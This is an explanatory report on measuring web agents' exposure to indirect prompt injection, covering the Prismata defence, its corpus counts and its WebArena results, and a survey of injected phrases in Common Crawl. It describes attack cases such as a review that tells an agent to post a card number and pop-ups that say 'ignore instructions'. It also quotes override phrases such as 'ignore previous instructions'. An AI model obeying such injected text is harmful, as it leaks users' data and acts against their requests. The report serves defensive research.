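# Measuring the attack surface of web agents from large collections of web pages

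## What is a web agent's attack surface, and what can page collections say about it?

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user, by clicking, typing or fetching further pages. Examples include OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source program Browser Use. In each, a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, chooses what to do next, and ordinary software carries out the choice in a browser. Much of the text that reaches the model comes from people who are neither the user nor the site's owner, and a few of them want to give the agent their own instructions. The agent's attack surface is all the places where such an outsider can put content that reaches it, together with the actions that content could trigger.

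In 2026 researchers began to measure this attack surface by counting how often strangers' text appears in large stored collections of web pages, where on the page it appears, and how much of it is hostile. Some use these counts to argue that a defence covers nearly all cases, and others to argue that attacks are still rare. Whether the counts can support either conclusion depends on how an agent reads a page and how many things must go wrong before a piece of text does damage.

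*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a paper about a defence for web agents, uses a shopping page as its example. The site's developer wrote the menus and the purchase button. Customers wrote the reviews, independent merchants wrote the seller listings, and an advertising network filled a box at the side. Page content from anyone other than the site's developer is called untrusted content. The reviews are also user-generated content, meaning content posted by members of the public. If a customer, Alice, asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read untrusted content to do so, even though nobody has broken into the site.

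### How an agent reads the page

A browser builds every page into a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. On the shopping page, one branch holds the reviews section, which contains individual reviews, each with a paragraph of text and perhaps a "Reply" button. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in which an agent works. The agent observes the page, the model picks an action, software executes it, and the result goes back to the model for another round. Observing the page can mean several different things.

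The crudest method strips out the page's code and gives the model only the remaining text. A review by Eve, the attacker, then appears as a few sentences among many, with little to show where the shop's description ends and the review begins. Agents that read the page's HTML source code, such as Browser Use, keep the tags and attributes, so a class name like "review-card" still identifies the review. These agents also read content that isn't on the shopper's screen, including code comments, hidden elements and text far below the visible part of the page.

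Other agents read the accessibility tree, a condensed version of the page that lists headings, links, buttons and form fields by role and label. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows one wiki home page in several forms. The nested tags in the page's HTML become short numbered lines in the tree, each giving a heading, a paragraph or a clickable link.

Operator and the computer-use modes of Claude and Gemini rely on screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents of this type with only the screenshot, without page text or a list of elements. Such agents cannot see a review near the bottom of the page until they scroll to it, and they never see an instruction in an HTML comment. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Mind the Web* (2025) that an agent that relies on the DOM alone may miss words inside an advertisement's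 image, which screenshot-based agents can read.

The attack surface depends on both the page and the agent. Counting text written by strangers in stored HTML measures what an HTML-reading agent would receive, but a screenshot agent would receive something different from the same page.

### Why a review can work as an instruction

Whatever form the page takes, software joins it with the developer's standing instructions and Alice's request into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the model predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate the command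 from the data so that the database engine never runs the data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation inside it.

Developers try to mark the boundary by putting the page between delimiters, labeling who is speaking, or warning the model about outside text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that the labels are themselves tokens, so an attacker can write text that imitates them. As long as the system decides what to obey purely from the content of the text, some possible text will get past the boundary. This argument rules out a guarantee of security, but it doesn't show how often any particular text would succeed against a well-trained model.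 That rate may be very low, but it has to be measured.

This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, written so that the system follows it as an instruction. In Villa and Tan's example, Eve posts a review containing an instruction to reply with the customer's credit card details. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, the agent uses only normal features of the shop to open the reply box and post the card number where Eve can read it.

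Villa and Tan call this cross-site prompting, after cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a malicious script onto an honest site and the victim's browser runs it. In both cases the site is benign, and the attacker uses the privileges of whoever visits. The defenses against cross-site scripting don't carry over. Sites block malicious scripts by removing executable code from what customers submit, and they isolate advertisements in frames. Eve's review contains no code to remove, and a frame no longer isolates an advertisement's words once they are in the model's context. Villa and Tan's definition excludes a fake review that merely persuades the agent to buy the wrong tie. Shops had that problem long before agents, and the agent in that case has not gone beyond its task.

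### Where the pages come from

Researchers use stored web pages to find out how much of the web resembles Alice's shop. The largest public collection belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that crawls the web about once a month and publishes the results for free. Its archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl calls its dataset "a sample of the web" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and its crawler skips sites whose owners opt out.

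Tranco ranks a million popular domains by averaging several providers' rankings over 30 days, but it doesn't include the sites' pages. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2019, *Tranco*) built it because security researchers relied on popularity rankings without questioning them, and the team had found that those rankings disagreed with each other, changed from day to day and could be manipulated. A typical use is to choose which sites to examine in Common Crawl. Villa and Tan, for example, started with Tranco's top 10,000.

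*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is far smaller than Common Crawl. Paid workers invented 2,350 tasks on 137 websites popular in the United States and carried them out while a tool saved the page at every step. The dataset therefore includes pages in the middle of use, such as after a search or with a form half filled in. The pages average 1,135 elements each. Like Common Crawl, Mind2Web is not a random sample of the pages that agents visit.

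### Three rates

People who cite these collections tend to confuse three quantities. One is the structural rate, which is how often untrusted content occupies a given position on pages, whether or not it is hostile. One example is the share of "Reply" buttons that sit inside a customer's text. Villa and Tan measured one such rate and found that 1.2% of about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content lay on the path to something an agent could click or fill in.

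The hostile rate is the share of pages or sites that contain text written to steer an AI system against its user's instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, or about eight in a million. The encounter rate is how often an agent doing real tasks comes across a given kind of content. Measuring it requires observing agents at work, or at least knowing which pages they visit.

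These numbers can vary independently. A shop may have reviews on every page, none of them hostile. One hostile review of a best-selling kettle adds only one page to the hostile count but may reach thousands of agents, while ten thousand hostile pages on an abandoned site reach none. The 1.2% refers to places where a stranger's text appears, whether or not any of that text is hostile.

### From a review to a loss

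For Eve's review to hurt Alice, four things must happen during one task. The agent meets untrusted content (U), the content is hostile (H), the model follows it (F), and a harmful action is available (A). Multiplying the probabilities gives

P(harm) = P(U) × P(H | U) × P(F | U, H) × P(A | U, H, F)

where the upright bar means "given". Shapira and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence from the attacker's side, as injection, perception, interpretation and execution.

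Because P(H | U) is conditional on U, it is the chance of something hostile in the untrusted content that agents actually encounter, which can differ greatly from the hostile share of all stored pages. Attack studies usually combine the last two factors into the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose 80% of shopping tasks involve text written by strangers, one in ten thousand of those tasks includes hostile text, the model follows 4% of the hostile text it reads, and it has the means to do harm half the time. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 1.6 in a million tasks. If attackers move to popular products and the second figure rises to one in a hundred, the risk rises to 1.6 in ten thousand, even though neither the model nor the site has changed.

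| Link | On the shopping page | What stored pages can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent meets untrusted content | It reads reviews, listings or advertisements | How many pages carry such content, and where; nothing about which pages agents open |
| Content is hostile | Eve's review is among them | How many stored pages hold recognisable hostile text, each page counting once however many agents visit it |
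| Model follows it | It treats the review as part of the job | Nothing directly, though the text can serve as test material |
| Harmful action is available | The agent can post, pay or change settings | Which buttons and forms the page has, but not what the agent may do with them |

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they found, asking each model to summarize the surrounding page. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, in 1.1% when they received HTML or a snapshot of the rendered page, and in 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. This is probably because HTML shows the model that an instruction was hidden, while plain text doesn't. But part of the difference comes from failed runs. About a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in errors because the input was too long, which lowers the rate without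 showing that the models resisted the injections.

Shapira and colleagues wrote their own injections to fit the agent's task and report success rates of 80% to 100%, depending on the attack. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from agents with browsers and the other from models writing summaries, but the difference in set-up alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Most of the hostile text in the Khodayari collection addresses crawlers and scrapers, and none of it was written for Alice's agent. A page collection can provide a value of P(F | U, H) for attacks that people have already posted, which may be much lower than the value for a carefully designed attack.

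The last link depends mainly on the product, and archives of pages don't record what each product's agent can access or do. An agent that runs as an extension in Alice's own browser can use the accounts she is logged into, while one in a remote, isolated browser normally starts with none. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found wide differences in what the agent could read and do. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's content. In the least restrictive browsers, a successful injection gets around this policy, so it protects the user only as well as the agent resists injections. They demonstrated the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found the preconditions for it in three other browsers.

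The structural rate also helps in assessing defences. Villa and Tan's system decides whether Alice's task needs a given button by looking only at the button's critical path, the chain of elements from the root of the DOM down to the button. Eve's words can't influence the decision unless they are on that path. The structural rate measures how often they are, which is relevant to the actions open to an agent that uses the defence. A low rate doesn't show that an agent without the defence is safe.

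### Why measure first

Every defence depends on assumptions about what pages look like, and those assumptions may be wrong. Villa and Tan's design needs strangers' text to stay off the path to most buttons. Where the text is on the path, the design needs a structural cue, such as a "Reviews" heading, to come before it. They tested both assumptions on stored pages. If half of all buttons had been inside customers' text, the design would have been a poor one, and trials on a handful of demonstration shops might never have revealed the problem.

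Measurement also shows which channels are most worth defending. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in parts of the page or the server's response that a browser never displays. A filter that checks only the visible page would miss all of these. They hardly matter for an agent that works from screenshots, and its designers would do better to focus on pictures and pop-ups.

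A detector that searches for tell-tale phrases also raises false alarms on text about prompt injection. When Google scanned Common Crawl in 2026, it got an overwhelming number of false detections, many of them from research papers, educational posts and security articles. The phrase list that Khodayari and colleagues compiled matched 27,860 passages in Common Crawl, of which 12,075 remained after checking. More than half the matches were harmless, and an agent that stopped at each of them would be of little use for reading about computer security.

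## How often does text from strangers sit on the path to a button or link?

The security argument for Prismata, the defence that Villa and Tan published in July 2026, depends partly on their count of how rarely text from strangers sits on a button's critical path. If they counted the wrong thing, the defence protects less than it appears to.

### Why a click is hard to judge

Some AI agents work through tools with descriptive names and typed arguments. A call to "send_email" with a recipient, a subject and a body shows what is about to happen, so a security program can block it if the recipient is unknown. A web agent instead issues a command like "click element 101". On Alice's shopping page, that click might buy the bow tie, open a reply to Eve's review or follow an advertisement, depending on where element 101 is on the page. A defence has to read the page to judge the click, and Eve wrote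 part of the page. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem.

Other researchers have met the same difficulty. CaMeL, a defence for tool-using agents, has a model write the whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything from outside. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) tested a screen-based version of CaMeL on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. It completed 13% of them, compared with 55% for an agent with no defence, probably because a plan written before seeing the page can't allow for what the page contains.

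In *ce llm ate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) confine the agent to a browser sandbox and name a "semantic gap" as one of the basic obstacles to enforcing rules there. According to Villa and Tan, this approach needs a detailed map of each site, which developers must write by hand. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) cover strangers' content with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. In their main experiments, they assume that the site's owner marks the parts to cover. On the three sites they labelled themselves, this took 15 to 30 selection rules per site.

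Prismata has to work with web pages as they are, without any help from site owners, so its designers needed to know what those pages are like.

### Judging one button at a time

Before the agent receives a page, Prismata runs a step called the action gate, which lists every button, link and form field on the page. For each one, it gives a language model only the critical path and the user's request. For a "Reset password" button, the model might receive a page, a header, an account menu, the words "Reset password", and the task of ordering a bow tie. The model classifies the button as irrelevant to the task, and Prismata disables it.

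Eve's review is in another branch of the tree, so the model receives the same text about "Reset password" whatever she writes. Villa and Tan call a label produced this way "injection-free". This property is strong but narrow, because the model can still misjudge a button without Eve's influence.

The agent itself may read the review later and believe it. It would then try to click a disabled button, but ordinary code, without a language model, would reject the click. That code checks each action's target against a list of permissions before the action reaches the browser. None of the agent's permitted actions can run a script.

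### Labelling from the root down

The gate loses its protection when a stranger's text is on the path itself. In one of Villa and Tan's examples, the path to the direct-message button runs through a profile section that contains a display name, which users choose themselves. The gate would read that name while deciding about the button.

For these cases Prismata has a second procedure, which adapts a model of computer integrity that Ken Biba wrote for the MITRE Corporation in 1977. In Biba's model, a trusted process may not read less trusted data ("no read down"), and a less trusted process may not alter more trusted data ("no write up"). These rules require everything to have a trust level already, but web pages don't come with trust levels, so Prismata uses a language model to infer them, one layer of the tree at a time.

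Starting at the root, the model assigns each element to one of four owners: the site's developer, a member of the public, a party the site hosts (such as a marketplace seller), or an outside company (such as an advertising network). It labels each element using only that element and its ancestors. Each label is final, and no element can receive a more trusted label than its parent.

Suppose the model encounters a box with the class name "review-card". The developer's name for the box is a structural cue that it contains untrusted content. The model labels the box as content from the public and applies the same label to everything inside without reading it.

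Villa and Tan also list visible headings such as "Reviews" among the cues. In ordinary HTML, a heading is usually a sibling of the list it introduces, so a rule that hides siblings would hide the heading too. They don't explain how the heading reaches the labelling model. The model probably relies mostly on class names and accessibility labels on the enclosing boxes.

A further model reads only Alice's request and decides which kinds of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription needs no reviews, so Prismata removes them from the agent's view. Choosing the best-reviewed tie does need them, and there the reviews remain as text that the agent can read but not click. Where the gate and the labelling procedure disagree about an element *e*, the stricter answer wins:

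permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), label(*e*))

An attacker who wants the agent to click a forbidden button therefore has to defeat both, and the obstacles depend on where the hostile text is.

| Position of Eve's text | What protects the decision about a button |
|---|---|
| Off the critical path | The gate never receives her text |
| On the path, after a structural cue | The labelling model fixes a low trust level before it reaches her text |
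| On the path, with no cue before it | Neither safeguard can keep her text out of the decision |

Even with no cue, the models may read Eve's text and still decide correctly, and any mistake affects only the elements beneath it. But the design offers no guarantee at positions without a cue, so Villa and Tan set out to show that these positions are rare.

### What they counted

They started with the top 10,000 domains in the Tranco ranking and drew 100 pages per domain from Common Crawl, the homepage and 99 others chosen at random. This produced 283,200 archived pages from 2,832 domains. They don't say why the other 7,000 or so domains were left out, though Common Crawl may have held too few pages from many of them.

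The count used one page per domain and an equal number of pages from Mind2Web, so the percentages are based on 5,664 pages rather than the larger collection of 283,200. That collection helped measure how often pages on one site repeat the same structure. When they do, Prismata can reuse a label without another call to a language model.

It's unclear how many sites the evidence comes from. The paper's introduction describes the sample as "1,500+" of the most visited sites, but its method section gives 2,832 domains, plus at most 137 more from Mind2Web. Perhaps only about 1,500 sites had any untrusted content, or perhaps the number in the introduction is left over from an earlier draft. Both sections give the same count of untrusted content, so the percentages don't change.

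Two language models annotated the pages. One assigned an owner to each element, using a prompt that Villa and Tan had refined against pages they checked by hand. The other read the path from the root to each untrusted element and marked where a structural cue first appeared. The paper reports no error rate for either model on these pages, and the last two counts below are so small that a few mistakes would matter.

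| What the models found | Count | Share of untrusted elements |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted elements | 90,408 | 100% |
| With something to click or fill in beneath them | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Of those, with no cue before the clickable element | 94 | 0.10% |
| Of those, where the clickable element is not a link | 15 | 0.017% |

"Something to click or fill in" here includes visible form fields, links, editable regions, and anything whose code marks it as responding to a click or the keyboard. The other 89,322 untrusted elements had none of these beneath them. Most of the untrusted elements (65,416) came from the Mind2Web half.

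Those Mind2Web pages had an average of 1,135 elements each, of which about 23 (2%) were untrusted. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) found a much higher proportion in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. They labelled 160 screens by hand, from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs, and classed 8,515 of the 20,744 visible items (41%) as untrusted.

Much of that gap comes from how the items are defined. Seip and colleagues include anything that someone other than the site's operator can influence, even a timestamp, but they count only visible items, whereas most elements in a DOM just provide structure. A different definition would have produced a number other than 90,408 for the same 5,664 pages, and every percentage in the table uses that number as its denominator.

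### A share of text or a share of buttons?

A bigger problem is the denominator: the 1.2% is the share of untrusted elements that have buttons beneath them. The security argument concerns whether a stranger's text can get into the decision about a particular button, so the relevant figure for a whole collection would be the share of buttons that have untrusted elements above them.

Write *U* for the untrusted elements on a page and *A* for the elements an agent can act on. The two quantities are

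share of text = (members of *U* with a member of *A* beneath them) / |*U*|

share of buttons = (members of *A* with a member of *U* above them) / |*A*|

and they can be as far apart as you like. Here is a small invented marketplace page:

```
page
├── header
│   ├── search box                            can act
│   └── cart link                             can act
└── panel, labelled with the seller's name    untrusted
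    ├── 99 lines of the seller's description  untrusted
    └── 10 buttons (buy, message, follow...)  can act
```

The seller chose the name on the panel, and the panel encloses all ten buttons, so the name is on the critical path to each of them. The 99 lines of description sit beside the buttons, so they are not on any button's path. This means that one of the 100 untrusted elements, or 1%, is on the path to a button, which is close to the published figure. However, ten of the 12 elements that an agent can act on, or 83%, have the seller's name on their path.

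If the seller writes another 900 lines of description, the share of text drops to 0.1%, but the ten buttons are as exposed as before.

The share of untrusted elements with a link beneath them can also be high when few links are exposed. For example, a forum page might have 99 menu links and one more link inside five nested quotations. All five quotations are untrusted elements with a link beneath them, so the share is 100%, but only one of the page's 100 links is exposed.

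Villa and Tan don't publish the number of actionable elements in their sample, so readers can't convert one share into the other. Suppose each page had 100, for a total of 566,400. If each of the 1,086 untrusted elements stood above one actionable element, with no overlap, 0.19% of actionable elements would be exposed. With 20 under each, still with no overlap, the share would be 3.8%. The share of actionable elements exposed, which the argument depends on, could therefore be well below 1.2% or several times higher.

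Text from strangers may sit on the path to a button or link more often on some sites, such as forums. Seip and colleagues had to add a special provision to their labelling rules for trusted controls scattered through user content, such as the vote button at the bottom of a post. On a thread with a vote button and a reply button under every post, a large part of the page's buttons may have a poster's words somewhere above them.

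A related gap concerns the text of the button or link itself. On a forum's front page, each thread title is usually a link, worded by the person who started the thread. The gate uses that title to evaluate the link. But the title has nothing clickable beneath it, so if the count works as the paper describes, it falls among the 98.8% that look harmless. Villa and Tan acknowledge that an element's own text may be compromised, and a class name such as "thread-title" would often provide a cue. But their count doesn't show how often this happens, and it must be fairly common on marketplaces and forums.

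### The same cases, counted by page

Agents work through pages, so the share of pages affected also matters. The 94 cases without a cue appear on at most 1.7% of the 5,664 pages, and the 15 that remain after excluding links appear on at most 0.26%. The actual shares may be lower because several cases may be on the same page.

"One in a thousand" and "up to one page in sixty" both correctly describe the same 94 findings, but they leave quite different impressions. An attacker free to choose where to post would start with the pages where strangers' text sits on the path to a button or link.

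The 0.10% also combines two rates that are better considered separately. Text from strangers has something clickable beneath it 1.2% of the time, and in 8.7% of those cases no cue comes first.

That assumes the labelling model detects every cue. The annotating model had an easier task because it saw the whole path, including the untrusted element, before marking where the first cue appeared. In use, Prismata's labelling model must stop at that cue without seeing what follows. A class name like "card-body" means little until you know that the card holds a review.

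Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from pages on three sites and asked a model to identify the untrusted regions from the structure alone. It missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking and about 10% on GitLab (calculated from their published shares). Most class names on Booking are meaningless strings of characters, so the model had to rely on a few descriptive tags and the general layout.

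Seip and colleagues ran the same method on 115 web pages to compare it with their own. Under their broader definition, and counting individual items rather than groups, it missed 37% of the untrusted free text with one model and 44% with another. Their own method, which hides everything that no rule has cleared, missed no free text, but on web pages it also hid between 56% and 77% of the trusted content.

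Neither study tests Prismata, whose labelling model works layer by layer and can read the developer's own wording. But both give reason to doubt that a model will spot nearly every cue that is present.

### Does following a link change anything?

The fall from 94 cases to 15 depends on treating links as safe. A browser normally follows a link by sending a GET request, the kind meant for retrieving a page. Villa and Tan assume that sites follow good practice, so that a GET request within a site changes nothing there. If so, an attacker gains little by having the agent follow a link within the site. Villa and Tan leave out links to other sites because they define cross-site prompting as taking place within one site.

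Good practice here is a convention that browsers don't enforce. O'Reilly's 2002 HTTP textbook warns that a "safe" method isn't guaranteed to do nothing, because the site's developers decide what it does. Log-out links and one-click unsubscribe links are familiar exceptions to the convention. Villa and Tan limit the 0.017% figure to sites that follow it, but they didn't check how many of the sampled sites do.

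Of the 79 links, 57 are plain links with an address. The page's code gives the other 22 the *role* of a link, which tells screen readers how to announce them. Developers often use that role for an element that runs a script when clicked, and the script can do anything the site allows, so it may also be wrong to set these 22 aside. Setting aside only the 57 plain links leaves 37 cases, which is 0.04% of the untrusted elements and up to 0.65% of the pages.

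When an agent follows a link to another site, the danger comes from what it reads there. The agent can't change the address behind an existing link, so clicking it won't send Alice's card number anywhere. But Prismata trusts whatever a site's developer wrote, so if the link leads to Eve's own site, it trusts what Eve wrote. In the least restrictive browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined, harm that begins on her site can spread to other sites.

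Villa and Tan seem to agree when they test their defence. They count a click on a malicious link as a successful attack, and point out that attackers still use browser exploits that need only one click. Treating the same kind of click as harmless in the corpus study would be inconsistent, so 0.10% is the better figure to quote.

### How the defence performed

Villa and Tan ran each experiment three times in WebArena, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. They used three kinds of hostile pop-up, made to look like advertisements: an offer of a shortcut to finishing the task, a claim that the task was already complete, and a command to disregard the agent's instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content.

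| Condition | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Task success without Prismata | Task success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

With Prismata, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Ordinary task success also fell by 3.3 percentage points, which means the agent lost about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Prismata removed or restricted the hostile content in 93.1% of cases on average. Fewer attacks succeeded than this figure suggests because the agent sometimes ignored a pop-up that got through.

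The results are impressive, but they bear on the corpus study less directly than one would expect. In a pop-up attack, the thing to click is inside the attacker's content. This arrangement made up 1.2% of cases in the corpus study, and defending against it depends on recognising the pop-up as foreign and removing it. Far more often, the hostile text and the button the attacker wants clicked are in different places, and the gate provides the protection.

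The closest test of the gate used attacks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. The attacks had two goals, one of which was to make the agent change the email address on the user's account. Without Prismata, they succeeded once in 21 attempts at one goal and never in 21 attempts at the other, and with Prismata they never succeeded. A single prevented attack is very weak evidence that the gate works, though it is the part of the design that is meant to cover almost everything.

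Villa and Tan also tested attackers who adapt to the defence, using 20 tasks. The three attacks succeeded on 100%, 65% and 85% of the tasks without Prismata and on none with it. Their threat model allows an attacker several rounds against the labelling process, but they don't report how many rounds there were or how the attacks changed between them. With only 20 tasks, zero successes is also compatible with a true success rate above 10%.

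In a separate check of the labels, an expert annotated 20 WebArena pages, at about an hour a page. The check compared what the agent would have been allowed to see and use under the expert's labels and under those of six models. The expert would have rejected 1.3% of the elements that the most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, let through (a precision of 98.7%). That model also withheld 17% of what the expert would have allowed.

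The labelling model's ordinary mistakes (1.3%) may well be a larger weakness than the rare positions with no cue (0.10%), although the two figures have different units and aren't strictly comparable. On a page with 200 permitted elements, a rate of 1.3% means that two or three were permitted wrongly, even if no attacker touched the labels. Villa and Tan acknowledge that one wrong label on a critical element could let an attack through, although another part of the system might still contain it.

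Prismata makes an agent slower and somewhat more expensive. On the 20-task set, the cost of model calls rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and their combined duration rose from about 1,650 seconds to about 4,130. Without reusing earlier work, the run would have cost nearly $3 more. The repeated page structures in the larger collection matter because Prismata can reuse its work on them.

### What it leaves out

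Prismata works only on text, so it can't handle instructions inside images, though Villa and Tan think the same permissions could be mapped onto screenshots. They also concede that some tasks need every kind of content and full permission to act on it. For those tasks, they suggest handing the risky part to an isolated second agent.

Attacks that stay within the task are harder to prevent. When Alice's agent has to read reviews, Prismata leaves them visible, and Choudhary and colleagues object that the reviews can still influence the agent's actions. In their example, a shop owner, Bob, asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field, but the review contains a request to paste it into the title field instead. Both fields are in the same editing form, so a rule about which controls the task needs could easily permit both.

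Seip and colleagues tested a version of this in which the attacker leaves the action alone but substitutes a false detail, such as the wrong recipient for a report the user wanted to send. Agents without a defence fell for it in 39% or 44% of the tasks, depending on the model. Prismata's gate does little to prevent this, since the user did ask the agent to send the report. Like the fake review that leaves Alice with the wrong tie, such attacks fall outside what Villa and Tan set out to stop, so the structural rate doesn't cover the losses they cause.

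The agent in these tests was also fairly weak. It used GPT-5.4-mini, which completed 30% of tasks on the full WebArena benchmark, while Choudhary and colleagues got 55% task success on their WebArena tasks from undefended agents using Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. Newer models may also resist more of the attacks on their own. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest injections on Claude Opus 5 in its default settings and none succeeded, while two succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Nobody has measured how much Prismata would protect an agent like Opus 5 or how much it would interfere with its work.

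Villa and Tan also did not run Prismata on the pages they counted. The 0.10% comes from models that annotated pages from thousands of sites, and the 0.7% comes from a defended agent working on a handful of WebArena sites, which run on widely used open-source software. To relate the two figures, someone would have to run Prismata's labelling model on the 5,664 pages and see how many of the 992 cues it detects in time. Archived pages would be enough, since the model only has to read them.

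## How much text written to hijack AI systems is already on ordinary web pages?

Villa and Tan counted strangers' text whether or not it was hostile. The largest published count of hostile text is from Khodayari and colleagues (April 2026), who found it on about eight pages per million. That figure depends on what they searched for and what they counted as an injection.

### Searching for known phrases

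The team processed about half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a server name such as shop.example.com, and one company may run several. Fifty programs took the archive files in turn and stopped at 25 million addresses each. This half isn't strictly a random sample, but there is no obvious reason for the other half to differ.

Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases instead. They collected wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, most famously "ignore previous instructions". Then they identified recurring patterns in these wordings and substituted other verbs and nouns, such as "forget" for "ignore" and "commands" for "instructions". The final list had 3,963 phrases.

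The Aho–Corasick algorithm searches for all 3,963 phrases in a single reading of each page, rather than one reading per phrase. It arranges the phrases in a tree, where phrases that begin with the same letters share a branch, and moves through the tree as it reads the page letter by letter. When the next letter doesn't fit the current branch, the algorithm follows a stored link to the longest other phrase beginning that matches the letters just read, so it never has to reread any of the page. The search time grows with the length of the page and hardly at all with the number of phrases.

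The search produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages and 999 hosts, and the next job was to remove the harmless ones.

### How much of the checking was done by hand?

For each match, the team saved the surrounding 1,000 characters and noted where in the server's response it appeared. They grouped matches with similar surrounding text and location, inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups, and applied each verdict to other matches with the same surrounding tags, address pattern and topic. Two reviewers then opened representative pages for the remaining matches in a browser, prioritizing hidden text, and read any matches still unresolved one at a time. They asked whether the text works as an instruction to an automated system or only describes or quotes one. This left 12,075 confirmed instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

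Every match received a label, but people didn't read all of them. The reviewers split the material in half and cross-checked 200 entries from each half. They settled disagreements by discussion but don't report how many there were.

The biggest exception is HTTP response headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every header match without review, reasoning plausibly that such phrases have no place in a standard header. They call this rule conservative, but it is the more generous choice because skipping review can only add to the count.

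At least 5,408 of the 12,075 instances (45%) were in headers. If those were all the header matches, about 22,450 matches came from elsewhere, and 6,667 of them (30%) were real. The phrase list was therefore less accurate on the pages themselves than the overall confirmation rate of 43% suggests.

### Eight pages and eleven hosts per million

The team also searched Censys and Shodan for the phrases on its list. These two services scan the internet by IP address, so they can find servers that no page links to.

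| Source | Matches | Confirmed instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| Combined | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

The combined host count is slightly below the sum because some hosts appeared in more than one source. Only the Common Crawl row can be used to calculate a rate, because Censys and Shodan returned only matching pages, with no count of the pages that didn't match.

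Dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by Common Crawl's 24.8 million gives 82 per million, about seven times too high. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a blogger's close reading of the study, warns against this mistake. The extra hosts may reflect only a few separate decisions to post something. One instruction accounts for 1,018 hosts, and one type of header for 1,017, which suggests a single product or a configuration that people copied.

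Common Crawl alone gives

page rate = 9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 8.1 per million

host rate = 285 / 24.8 million ≈ 11.5 per million

The page rate is the chance that a page picked at random from the archive contains an injection. The host rate better reflects how many people or companies are involved. The page rate is lower than the host rate because affected hosts had an average of 34 affected pages each, while the crawl held about 48 pages per host overall (11.5 × 34/48 ≈ 8.1).

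A few hosts can also change the page rate much more than the host rate. One template, an instruction for the model to tell a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Almost all of those pages must come from Common Crawl, since the other two sources rarely had more than one page per host. If the owners of these two hosts had deleted the text before the crawl, the page rate would have been about 6.8 per million instead of 8.1, and the host rate would have barely changed.

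Neither is an encounter rate, and the text was rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites.

### Who put the text there?

Khodayari and colleagues attribute 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances to site operators. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for someone else, such as a job advertisement or a marketplace listing. Users' posts, such as Eve's review of the bow tie, account for the remaining 1.8%, which is about 217 instances, or one for every 5.5 million pages.

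The label "site operator" is based on where the text is, so it would also cover text that came from a break-in, a plug-in or an advertising script, as trackr.live points out. The share written by site owners is therefore probably somewhat below 80.6%.

Even so, defences like those of Villa and Tan and of Nikolić and colleagues were not designed for most of the known hostile text, because it comes from site owners, whom they trust. They guard against hostile text from outsiders, which is on 2,185 pages, or about 2 per million.

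But much of the site operators' text would never reach Alice's agent, because an agent that works from the DOM or from screenshots doesn't receive the response headers. Excluding the 5,408 header instances leaves 6,667, on at most 5.6 pages per million. The outsiders' share then rises from 19% to about 35%, while site operators still account for nearly two thirds.

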